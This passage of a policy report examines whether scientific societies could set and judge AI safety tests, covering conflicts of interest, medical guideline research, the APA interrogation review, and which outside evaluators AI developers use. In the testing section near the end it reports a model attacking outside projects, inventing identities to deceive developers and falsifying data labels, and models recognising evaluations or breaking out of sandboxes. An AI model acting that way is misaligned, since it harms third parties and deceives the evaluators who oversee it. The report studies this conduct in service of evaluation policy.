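- A debate in the main programme would address a question on which researchers disagree, with surveys of the community before and after.

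The debate would be the easiest to try. NeurIPS has already run experiments on its own peer review, and language processing researchers surveyed their field on controversial questions in 2022. If 45 per cent of respondents trusted a certain safety test before a debate and 70 per cent did afterwards, the organisers would know that opinion had shifted, but they would still have to decide whether 70 per cent was a consensus. Bommasani defines consensus as "general agreement among experts", which doesn't specify a percentage.

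The comparison with climate science is weakest on the role of governments. Bommasani attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' deep involvement, and governments that have approved a summary find it hard to dispute later. His pilots give governments no such role, so a regulator could ignore the result. After he wrote the paper, the United Nations formed a scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC. The panel has the link to governments that NeurIPS lacks, but Bommasani thought its function was still unclear and that opposition from President Trump might endanger it.

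### The objections to a NeurIPS consensus

Bommasani argues that policy is part of NeurIPS's job, though many researchers would disagree. He says that the conference already helps to form scientific consensus through peer review, that it accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has always grown. He would limit it to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests to trust, and exclude the question of whether governments should regulate AI at all. His argument is good for validity and reliability, but less convincing for pass marks, which also depend on values.

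Some AI researchers expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. Some people would say this is too much disagreement, but Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC's long effort, and that opponents can sometimes agree on better measurement or on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, two researchers who differ about the chance of catastrophe could both accept that a certain test is too easy to cheat on.

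But Bommasani also acknowledges a criticism of the IPCC, that a group that needs agreement tends to favour expected outcomes with numerical estimates and so may play down extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A consensus process might therefore endorse good tests of factual accuracy long before it agreed on any test for loss of control, and officials could wrongly take the lack of an agreed test as reassurance. AI experts can also agree that extreme risks are unlikely and later change their minds, as the AAAI panel of 2009 shows.

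The third objection is that NeurIPS depends on industry. Companies help fund it, send many of its attendees, and have staff among its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems inadequate, because a reviewer who works with an author can let someone else judge the paper, but a conference that relies on the AI industry for money can't step aside from deciding which tests the industry should face. It would need some other protection, such as separate funding for the working group or a rule that developers' employees can give evidence but not take part in the decision.

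Bommasani considered other hosts, including rival conferences and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which had recently held its first conference. He thought the association might hold promise, but that it had no track record comparable to that of NeurIPS and it was too early to know what it would do. In Haas's terms, the association may have one advantage, because its members presumably share an aim, whereas NeurIPS brings together AI researchers of all kinds. A shared aim would also make it easier for critics to dismiss the association's conclusions as those of a pressure group.

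### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct for AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from two differences between safety research and ordinary AI research. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that it won't do something, even when people try to make it. Safety researchers also have to consider rare disasters, and average performance, which most benchmarks report, is a poor guide to those.

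If a model gives no dangerous replies in 500 randomly chosen test conversations, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent, so a million similar conversations could still include about 6,000 failures. The calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the test conversations and that the model doesn't behave better because it has detected the test.

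The code sets out eight principles, including independent verification, and provides a scoring guide for conferences, funders and laboratories. It also has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can withhold dangerous or commercially secret details and still publish the rest. The code is meant to give outsiders enough of a record to check a safety claim, but it would not certify any model as safe.

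Navaie checked ten alignment papers to see how far current research falls short. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions.

| What the paper contains | Share of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A substantive statement of limits or remaining risk | 90% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% |
| Adequate transparency and disclosure | 10% |
| Complete reporting | 10% |
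| An independent replication, audit or red-team study of the main claim | 0% |

Navaie concludes from the last row that independent verification can't be common in the field. Ten papers is a small sample for that conclusion. If one paper in five had such a check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11 per cent of the time. Navaie was also the only person to code these papers, though a larger study with a second coder is under way. The conclusion is still plausible, since researchers earn more credit for a new finding than for checking someone else's.

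Navaie recognises that the first to adopt the code will be at a disadvantage. A team that waits four months for outsiders to repeat its experiment may see a rival publish first. A conference could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same of everyone who submits, which a single laboratory can't do. So far, the code is only one academic's proposal.

### The letter to the Royal Society

The most dramatic appeal to a scientific body in 2026 came from mathematicians, who addressed it to an academy. Earlier, in June, more than 150 mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. They also objected that companies misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure a model's general reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. A vice-president of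 the International Mathematical Union wrote an endorsement of the declaration.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours with thousands of AI agents working in parallel. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that AI companies' race to solve famous problems could do lasting harm to the subject. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports their fear that people would lose sight of understanding, the purpose of solving problems.

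On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, of their "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development, which they saw as a danger to everyone. The number of signatories later rose to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education, but the organisers had by then invited other mathematicians to sign, so this isn't a count of fellows.

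The signatories wanted to speak independently of AI companies. Heads of these companies had themselves called for a slowdown, but sceptics could dismiss this as advertising or self-interest. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, could not sign because he has worked with the industry, but he supported the letter and published Green's announcement on his blog.

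The mathematicians wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now work at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of mathematics and may soon surpass them. From this they inferred that the models are very likely to be comparably strong, and improving as fast, in other technical areas, including cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents. If so, people shouldn't dismiss former AI employees' warnings about human extinction as hype.

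The weak step in the argument is generalising from mathematics to everything else, which is close to the inference that the Leiden Declaration had criticised three months earlier. The generalisation has some support, since GPT-5.5 outscored the virologists on SecureBio's test. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure as easily, and the 2025 trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI on the core tasks.

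The Royal Society would be unusually well placed to test the mathematicians' inference, because it has distinguished members in many sciences. Virologists, chemists and computer security specialists could each write a set of unpublished problems as hard for them as research mathematics is for mathematicians, and a third-party evaluator could run the same models on every set. If the models did as well in virology as in mathematics, the inference would look much stronger. If they did far worse, ministers would know that the danger in virology was less immediate.

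In their letter, the mathematicians asked the Society for advocacy rather than a test, calling on it to "use its influence to convey this view to government and the media". Urgency partly explains this, since a good set of problems takes months to write and they warn that it may be too late to act by the time the public sees the danger.

If the Society gave a public answer, it attracted little notice. Nurse had begun his term the previous December with interviews about research funding and the cost of visas, according to the Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025). A declaration of emergency would have been awkward for a body whose fellows include Elon Musk, the head of an AI company. The Society had taken a more cautious role after the AI Safety Summit of 2023. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* records that the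 Society and the other three UK national academies offered experts to help watch for new risks and respond to them.

By December 2026 the British government was similarly alarmed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his assessment to conversations with the UK AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. The mathematicians may have made ministers more willing to listen, but Burnham turned to the institute for new international standards and offered its staff to evaluate the companies' models.

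## Conflicts of interest among members and leaders

The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society in September 2026 accepted only signatories without significant ties to AI companies, which ruled out Terence Tao. This protected their letter from the suspicion that company ties had influenced it, but AI also threatens mathematicians' own work. Sceptics who discount a chief executive's warning because he owns shares could also discount one from people whose profession is at risk, though both warnings could still be correct.

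A conflict of interest doesn't imply that anyone has behaved badly. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, defined it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or professional advancement, will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as patients' health. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes this definition. The institute rates a conflict by how likely it is to distort a judgement and how much harm that would do. The likelihood depends partly on how much discretion the person has. A virologist who marks a model's answers against a fixed key has little discretion, so a consulting fee from a developer matters less for her than for the person who chooses the pass mark.

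### Money, work and reputation

The most familiar conflict of interest is money from the industry being judged. The two AAAI presidents who set up panels on the future of AI both worked for companies that sell it, Eric Horvitz for Microsoft and Francesca Rossi for IBM. The calm conclusions of Horvitz's panel suited Microsoft, but they also fit the evidence in 2009, when AI worked rather badly, so the conflict doesn't show that the panel was biased.

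Members of a profession can also have a conflict of interest without receiving anything from a company, because they may want to protect their own work. If a radiologists' society set the pass mark for software that reads scans without a radiologist, it would be deciding how soon its members faced cheaper competition. A high pass mark might protect patients, radiologists' jobs or both, and outsiders could not easily tell which the society intended. Microbiologists who advise on laboratory rules have the opposite incentive, because strict rules make their own work harder.

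Attachment to one's own theory or test does not appear in financial records. A virologist who spent months writing questions for SecureBio's benchmark might find it hard to admit that a rival test measured the danger better. SecureBio's staff also have a financial stake, because the organisation licenses its tests to developers. Attachment to a theory or test is nearly impossible to avoid, since someone who has never taken a position on how to test models is unlikely to know much about it.

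*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a framework that covers employers' interests as well as those of individuals. For example, a professor who has never taken money from a developer may work in a department that depends on developer funding.

### What companies pay the leaders of medical societies

Money is the easiest of these stakes to measure, and medicine has the best figures. Since 2013 a US government database, Open Payments, has listed what drug and device companies pay individual doctors. Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues (2020), in *Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry*, used it to study the leaders of ten associations. They asked specialists in each of the ten disease areas that cost the United States most to recommend a leading doctors' association, then listed everyone who sat on those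 associations' boards or councils between 2017 and 2019. For each of these 328 leaders, they added up payments from the year of service, the four years before it and the year after.

The database listed payments to 235 leaders, or 72 per cent. The true share could be higher, because 35 leaders were not doctors and so could not appear in it. The payments totalled almost $130 million, but the median for leaders who received any was about $32,000, and amounts differed enormously between associations.

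| Association | Leaders with ties | Median for those with ties | General payments, all leaders | Research payments, all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society of Clinical Oncology | 80% | $518,092 | $1.5m | $54.1m |
| American College of Rheumatology | 88% | $251,464 | $1.3m | $16.4m |
| North American Spine Society | 75% | $24,521 | $9.5m | $1.0m |
| American College of Physicians | 61% | $404 | $0.4m | $0.2m |
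| American Psychiatric Association | 37% | $212 | $0.1m | $0.2m |

About four-fifths of the money was for research, and most of that went to institutions where a leader was running a study. A cancer specialist whose hospital receives $2 million for a drug trial may personally receive none of it, but the trial can still advance her career. The spine specialists' leaders received most of their money as general payments, which include consulting fees, royalties and hospitality.

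The 72 per cent figure includes ties of any size. One board member of the American College of Physicians received $147 over four years, including $18 for food and drink. Payments linked to a board member of the American Society of Clinical Oncology came to $2.4 million over six years.

Moynihan and colleagues measured leaders' financial ties to industry but did not compare the decisions of leaders who received large payments with those of leaders who received none. They also searched 28 of the associations' guidelines for concerns about overdiagnosis and overuse, meaning diagnoses and treatments that do patients little good, and found explicit mentions in only six. But they had no comparison group of guidelines written by people without industry funding, so their results don't show whether money played a part.

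### Whether ties change the advice

Studies of guideline panels come closer to answering that question, because they can compare who sat on a panel with what it recommended. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found only 12 studies on the subject. A 2020 review pooled the evidence on whether conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations, and *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports its result as a relative risk of 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). If 50 in 100 panels without conflicts would recommend a drug, this estimate implies that 63 in 100 panels with conflicts would, though the confidence interval runs from about 47 to 85.

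*Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* draws a firmer conclusion, citing several studies in which guideline contributors with conflicts were more likely to recommend a treatment. Even a clear correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because companies may prefer to hire experts who already like their products.

The most direct evidence on screening concerns doctors' specialties and intellectual interests. Doctors have argued for decades about routine mammograms for women in their forties. Breast cancer is less common at that age than later, so a larger share of positive results are false, and expert bodies have recommended different starting ages. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force raised its starting age from 40 to 50 in 2009, while the American Cancer Society chose 45 in 2015.

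Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012), in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, compared 12 breast screening guidelines for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk, with 178 physician authors in total. Eight guidelines recommended routine screening, and five of those had a radiologist among their authors. None of the four that did not recommend it had one. Primary care doctors made up 38 per cent of physician authors on the guidelines that recommended routine screening, compared with 90 per cent on the others. The odds of a recommendation for screening also varied with how much the lead author had recently published on breast disease.

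Twelve guidelines are too few to establish whether having a radiologist on the panel makes a recommendation for screening more likely. If radiologists made no difference, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that all five panels that included one would be among the eight that favoured screening. Norris and colleagues estimated that guidelines with a radiologist had six times the odds of recommending screening, but the confidence interval ran from about a half to infinity. The evidence for a difference in the share of primary care doctors is statistically stronger.

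The comparison also can't show which guidelines were right. Radiologists find the cancers, while family doctors may see more of the women frightened by false alarms, so each group could honestly be giving most weight to what it knows best. A doctor's specialty doesn't determine their views either. In the survey *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations*, more than 80 per cent of family doctors and internists said they recommended mammograms to women in their forties, although primary care doctors had dominated the panels that did not recommend routine screening.

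A panel on AI testing could divide in the same way. Virologists who use chatbots every day and biosecurity specialists who think about attackers could read the same results and choose different thresholds, even if no developer paid any of them. Whoever appoints the panel may therefore strongly influence the threshold before anyone looks at the evidence.

### The interrogation guidelines of 2005

The worst known failure of a society writing rules for its own members also had little to do with personal payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government authorised harsh methods for interrogating prisoners, such as sleep deprivation and forced "stress positions". Psychologists supported some interrogations, and the American Psychological Association (APA) had to decide what they could ethically do. In June 2005 an APA task force met for three days and produced 12 guidelines. The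 board adopted them as policy less than a week later, on an emergency basis.

In November 2014, after years of criticism, the board hired David Hoffman of the law firm Sidley Austin to find out whether APA had colluded with the government. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) interviewed 148 people and drew on more than 50,000 documents for *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*. They concluded that APA's ethics director and other APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines so general that they restricted interrogators no more than the department's own rules did.

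The guidelines forbade psychologists to take part in torture, but APA officials knew that the government defined the word very narrowly. An earlier draft would have restricted methods that deliberately caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. A Defense Department official on the task force handwrote a replacement that omitted the restriction.

APA's main motive, according to Hoffman and colleagues, was to "curry favor" with the department. The department employed many psychologists, paid for research, and had run a project that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs. In 2005 it was also deciding what part psychologists would play in interrogations, and APA did not want them to lose the leading role to psychiatrists. APA's leaders also wanted good publicity.

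The head of APA's practice directorate, its most influential department, also had a personal conflict. He took part in the discussions while his wife was the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo Bay. Several APA officials knew this but neither disclosed it nor excluded him.

Hoffman and colleagues rejected some of the critics' accusations. They found no evidence that APA officials knew of the programme of "enhanced" interrogation, though the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out more. A much-criticised change to APA's ethics code, which let psychologists follow a law or an order that conflicted with the code, came before the attacks of 2001. The lawyers also acknowledged that they had no power to compel testimony and no security clearance.

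APA accepted the central finding. Susan McDaniel, a member of the committee that oversaw the review for APA, spoke of "troubling instances of collusion", according to Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2015). But several of the people the review named reject the finding. Their replies appear in *The Hoffman Report*, a page kept by the Society for Military Psychology, a division of APA. In October 2015, four of them objected that the review left out "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines that governed interrogations at the time. If those guidelines did prevent abuse, it would matter much less that APA had asked for nothing stricter. A task force of the division also questioned the accuracy and completeness of the review, which had cost almost $5 million.

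In 2016 APA rehired Hoffman to consider these objections to his own work. Former chairs of its ethics committee then wrote to the board about the conflict of interest this might create.

Three retired military psychologists sued for defamation, alleging that the review falsely accused them of promoting torture. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023), a trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals panel in Washington revived it on 15 May 2026. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants' request for a rehearing by the full court, explains that the panel focused on whether a reasonable juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the review. The panel did not decide whether the review was accurate, only that the case could continue.

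The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted reforms within weeks of the review. Its *COR Action Regarding Interrogations* (2015) reports that the Council voted 157 to 1 that August to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The ban was not enforceable at first because the Council had not amended the ethics code. Lambert (2016), in *Human Rights and Policy*, noted continuing doubts about enforcement and a press report that the Pentagon had asked APA to retract the ban.

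The Council also created a panel that included non-psychologists to review the ethics office. It voted to have members of the Council, boards and committees sign a statement of conflict-of-interest principles every year, according to Division 46 Amplifier, the newsletter of another APA division. Pharmacy Times' *Independent Review Cites Collusion Among APA Individuals and Defense Department Officials* adds that the board voted to evaluate its policies on conflicts of interest involving policy and relationships as well as money.

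If Hoffman and colleagues are right, APA mainly wanted work and standing for its profession, so a disclosure form that covered only officials' consulting fees would have missed most of what went wrong. AI developers can offer a society something similar, such as jobs for its members or early access to models. A society that had grown too close to a developer might publish a guideline that required no more than the developer's existing tests. Outsiders could look for this by comparing the guideline with the developer's earlier system cards, though the two might also match because the tests were already good.

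### Ties to AI developers

The United States has no counterpart to Open Payments for AI, so the public cannot look up what a developer pays a computer scientist, psychologist or virologist and has to rely on job titles and voluntary disclosures. Job titles understate these ties. Rossi's panellists, for example, listed their employers, but such a list leaves out grants, consulting and free computing time. In medicine, most of the money that Moynihan and colleagues traced was research funding, which a list of employers would also miss.

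A conference such as NeurIPS depends on industry for money and attendees, so it has an institutional conflict of interest even if every member of a particular committee is independent. University researchers can also depend on industry, because those who study the strongest closed models need access to them, and a developer can give some groups more access than others.

Some fellows of the Royal Society run AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. According to Times Higher Education, Musk remained a fellow after the Society resisted widespread calls from other fellows in 2025 to expel him. Those fellows objected to his part in cutting American research funding, so the dispute didn't test how the Society handles conflicts of interest involving AI.

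Neither Musk nor Hassabis speaks for the Society, and a fellow has less influence than a member of the committee that drafts a statement. Fellows with AI companies don't necessarily argue against caution either. Musk, for example, has joined other chief executives in calling for slower development. Conflicts of interest would be harder to resolve if the Society appointed a panel to design tests for AI models, because Hassabis would know more about the models than almost any other fellow, but the tests would apply to his own company's models.

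Developers also recruit specialists directly, as OpenAI did with its physicians. Paying them is acceptable, because good advice takes time and many experts can't afford to give it away. But a conflict arises if a society later wants to judge a developer's test and its best-qualified members helped write it. Those members may hope for more work from the developer, and they will probably be proud of the test.

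### What the remedies achieve

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but people often fail to disclose. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies and found that 53 per cent of their 254 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline disclosed any.

Organisations disclose even less about themselves. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, studied 95 bodies whose 290 guidelines were posted in a US government collection in 2012. Two-thirds of the bodies were professional associations. At least 63 per cent of the 95 received money from drug or device companies, but only four of the 290 guidelines disclosed such a relationship. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict, and a reader who learns that a panel's chair consults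 for a developer still doesn't know how far to discount the panel's advice.

A stricter rule requires most of a panel's members to be free of conflicts. Of the 60 organisations that described their safeguards to Campsall and colleagues, 41 said they had this rule. Yet 25 of those 41 had published a guideline in which most panel members disclosed financial ties to industry. The guidelines dated from 2012 and the survey began in December 2013, so some organisations may have adopted the rule after publishing them. Even when followed, the rule gives limited protection. On a panel of nine with five unconflicted members, the other four need to persuade only one person to win a vote.

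Campsall and colleagues also found that organisations with more safeguards made fewer positive recommendations about patented products. Each additional safeguard was associated with 9 per cent fewer such recommendations, so five more would be associated with about 38 per cent fewer if the pattern held. This is encouraging, but the safeguards may not be the cause, because organisations that are already more sceptical of products may also adopt more safeguards.

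The clearest evidence on enforcement comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres that publishes widely used guidelines. It allows panel members to receive at most $20,000 a year from one company and $50,000 from all companies, not counting research funding, meals or travel. Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues used Open Payments to find doctors who appeared to exceed these limits and checked whether they stayed on their panels for another full year (*Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*, 2024). In 2014 and 2015, more than four in five stayed, almost the same share as among other members.

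In 2016 researchers published a study of apparent violations, and the network restated its commitment to monitoring. From 2017 to 2020 only 47 per cent of members over the limits stayed, compared with 89 per cent of the others. Saririan and colleagues could not tell whether the network had asked anyone to resign, but the sudden change suggests that it had. They found no such improvement in the choice of new members. The limits were already in place when most violators were staying on, so the publicity probably mattered more than the policy's wording. AI researchers could adopt the same limits, but outsiders would have no database to check for violations.

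Recusal, in which a person with a conflict steps aside from a decision, is simple to carry out but requires someone to decide who has a conflict. In the survey by Campsall and colleagues, 36 of 60 organisations barred conflicted members from deliberating, drafting or voting on related recommendations. APA had to decide this quickly in August 2015, because Hoffman's review named some of the people who were about to vote on it. *Notes From the APA Council of Representatives Meeting*, by SIOP, the society for industrial and organisational psychologists, records that the Council decided recusals separately for each vote. Only one person stepped aside from the vote on the interrogation ban.

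Having members with a conflict of interest withdraw works when the conflict comes from a marriage or a consulting contract, but not when the whole profession shares the interest. At a meeting of psychologists, for example, everyone would have to withdraw if an interest in psychologists' work counted as a conflict.

Outside reviewers can examine a conflict of interest that a society's members share. Hoffman's team were not psychologists, and APA gave them access to its files and email. But APA chose and paid the reviewer, the review came ten years after the guidelines, and people are still in court over it. For a new test, it would be easier to put other professions on the panel from the start. If radiologists and family doctors tend to disagree about mammograms, a panel with both has to debate the question before it publishes. A panel on chatbots and suicide could likewise include helpline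 workers and people who have been through a crisis, alongside psychologists.

### Experts with ties

The usual objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know the systems best. Developers' staff know what data they trained a model on and which tests it has learned to recognise. A panel without that knowledge could endorse a test that measures very little.

In medicine, the shortage of independent experts may be smaller than people claim. Saririan and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cancer network's member centres have enough specialists without conflicts of interest to fill its panels. The American College of Physicians and the American Psychiatric Association also found leaders who had received little or nothing from industry. Such leaders may be easier to find, though, in fields with fewer drug trials and expensive devices.

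AI is a harder case, because a handful of companies control the strongest models. But much of judging a test requires no inside knowledge. A statistician can work out how many questions a benchmark needs, and a clinician can say whether a reply to a suicidal teenager is acceptable, without knowing how a company trained its model. A panel needs insiders for narrower issues, such as whether the test questions were in the training data.

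The panel could follow ACR's rule for hospitals and take information from developers but decide without them. However, an insider who answers only the panel's questions may not mention a flaw that nobody else has thought of. To reduce that risk, the panel could also invite developers to comment on a draft, and publish their comments with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

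## Which outside tests AI developers adopt

AI developers decide whether to run a professional society's tests, however carefully the society manages its conflicts of interest. According to their system cards for recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic have used tests from a government institute, nonprofits, testing companies, university researchers and individual experts, but apparently none from a professional scientific society.

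### Who tested the latest models

The table counts outsiders who tested five models from 2026, or who wrote tests that the developers ran on them. Each organisation counts once per developer, however many tests it ran. The table excludes tests that a developer wrote itself, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, even if paid specialists helped. Nonprofits and companies share a row because they do the same kind of work.

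| Origin | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra) | Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional scientific society | 0 | 0 |
| Government institute | 1 (UK AI Security Institute) | 1 (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Nonprofit evaluator or testing company | 5 (Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research) | 3 (Frontier Design, Gray Swan, METR) |
| University group | 1 (makers of ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark) | 1 (makers of ExploitGym) |
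| Individually recruited experts | 1 group (two experts on biological threats) | 1 group (participants in a biology exercise) |

The names for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a system card review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. Anthropic ran a Gray Swan benchmark on Mythos 5. For Opus 5, it reported ExploitGym results and cybersecurity tests by the UK institute. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists that model's outside testers, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the biology exercise.

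The count is a minimum because it excludes Google DeepMind, the chapters on biological and cybersecurity threats in the GPT-6 Astra card, and several benchmarks of unclear origin that Anthropic ran on Opus 5, any of which might involve a society. It also leaves out indirect influence. For example, a virologist who writes questions for SecureBio may have learned at a society's meetings what to ask.

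Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI planted tempting targets beside very hard hacking exercises, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute instead simulated a situation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For instance, it offered harmful code to an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it still took malicious action in 2 of 500 runs. The institute designed the test after seeing other models attack real projects.

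Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and to its reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

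A society's volunteers would struggle to do either job, which takes engineers, secure computers and a few free days at the developer's convenience.

### Published tests and private ones

A society could write and publish a test, but developers may not use it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built or maintained AI safety benchmarks. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. The researchers found them through professional networks and social media, spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, and analysed the transcripts for common themes.

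The participants in industry did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They needed results that could inform company decisions, so they relied on red-teaming, product usage records and user feedback. Benchmark makers also heard little about how their work was used. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but did not know whether any developer had adopted it. Another thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as PR, since it was unclear what should follow from a bad score.

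Five volunteers can't represent the industry, and the table shows that leading developers do run some published tests, though they may alter them first. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym and added its own planted targets to find out whether Astra would cheat. That was a sensible use of the benchmark, but its makers had not designed it to measure cheating. A developer could adapt a society's questions in the same way, and the society would have no say over the version whose score appears in the system card.

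Developers have even more control over tests of unreleased models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders usually get access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims using non-public information, and to examine the company as a whole instead of one model at a time. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

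The paper has dozens of authors from 27 organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, several universities and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. None of the organisations is a professional scientific society. Yet the paper proposes an accreditation programme for auditors, with extra endorsements for particular specialties, and societies know this kind of work well. A microbiologists' society could help set the examination for auditors who assess biological risk, which would influence every audit in that area without giving the society access to any model.

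### What can make a developer run a test

Law is the surest way to make a developer run a test, but legislators often leave the choice of test to others. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't list any. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rule with help from contractors such as SecureBio. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

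Under this rule, a society can't require anyone to run a test, but it could publish a list of the tests its specialists consider the best available, with reasons. An official who accepted a weaker test would then have to explain why. The US Supreme Court used the psychologists' *Standards* in much the same way in *Albemarle*.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

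The US government tests some AI models before release under an officially voluntary arrangement. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners vetted by the government. CAISI, a government institute, evaluated the model further during roughly two weeks of testing and limited release. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". But two weeks before the limited release began, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate.

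Scientific societies have no comparable power, but they could influence what CAISI tests. As a government institute, CAISI can consult whomever it chooses, and specialists' support would make it more credible. Advising CAISI would suit the microbiologists' society, which is used to advising the government.

Companies have also promised the White House that they would use outside testers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had signed. The first was to have both insiders and outsiders red-team their models. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

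Companies got no credit for anything they had done in private, and the scores don't show whether the promises changed their behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association, had the six highest scores. The forum may encourage good practice, or the companies that join it may already have had more to report. None of the 30 indicators mentions professional societies, so a company could get full marks without any contact with one.

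Customers influence which capability tests developers advertise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the company's model with results on a legal test from Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers; a coding test from Cognition, which sells an AI programmer; and a test on spreadsheets and financial reports from Artificial Analysis, which compares models. A lawyers' association could have written the legal test, but Harvey had a stronger reason to write it because it needed to choose between models.

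A society can use this pressure when its members buy the product, as radiologists do. It works less well for dangers to third parties, because few customers choose a chatbot for refusing to help with pathogens. Governments are an exception because they buy a lot of software and also have to consider the public's safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence.

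Insurance could work similarly, since an insurer that has to pay for a developer's mistakes has a reason to ask how the developer tests its models. But some insurers want to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to respond quickly to the insurers' requests to do so, and to require developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. These proposals don't show that insurers already determine what developers test.

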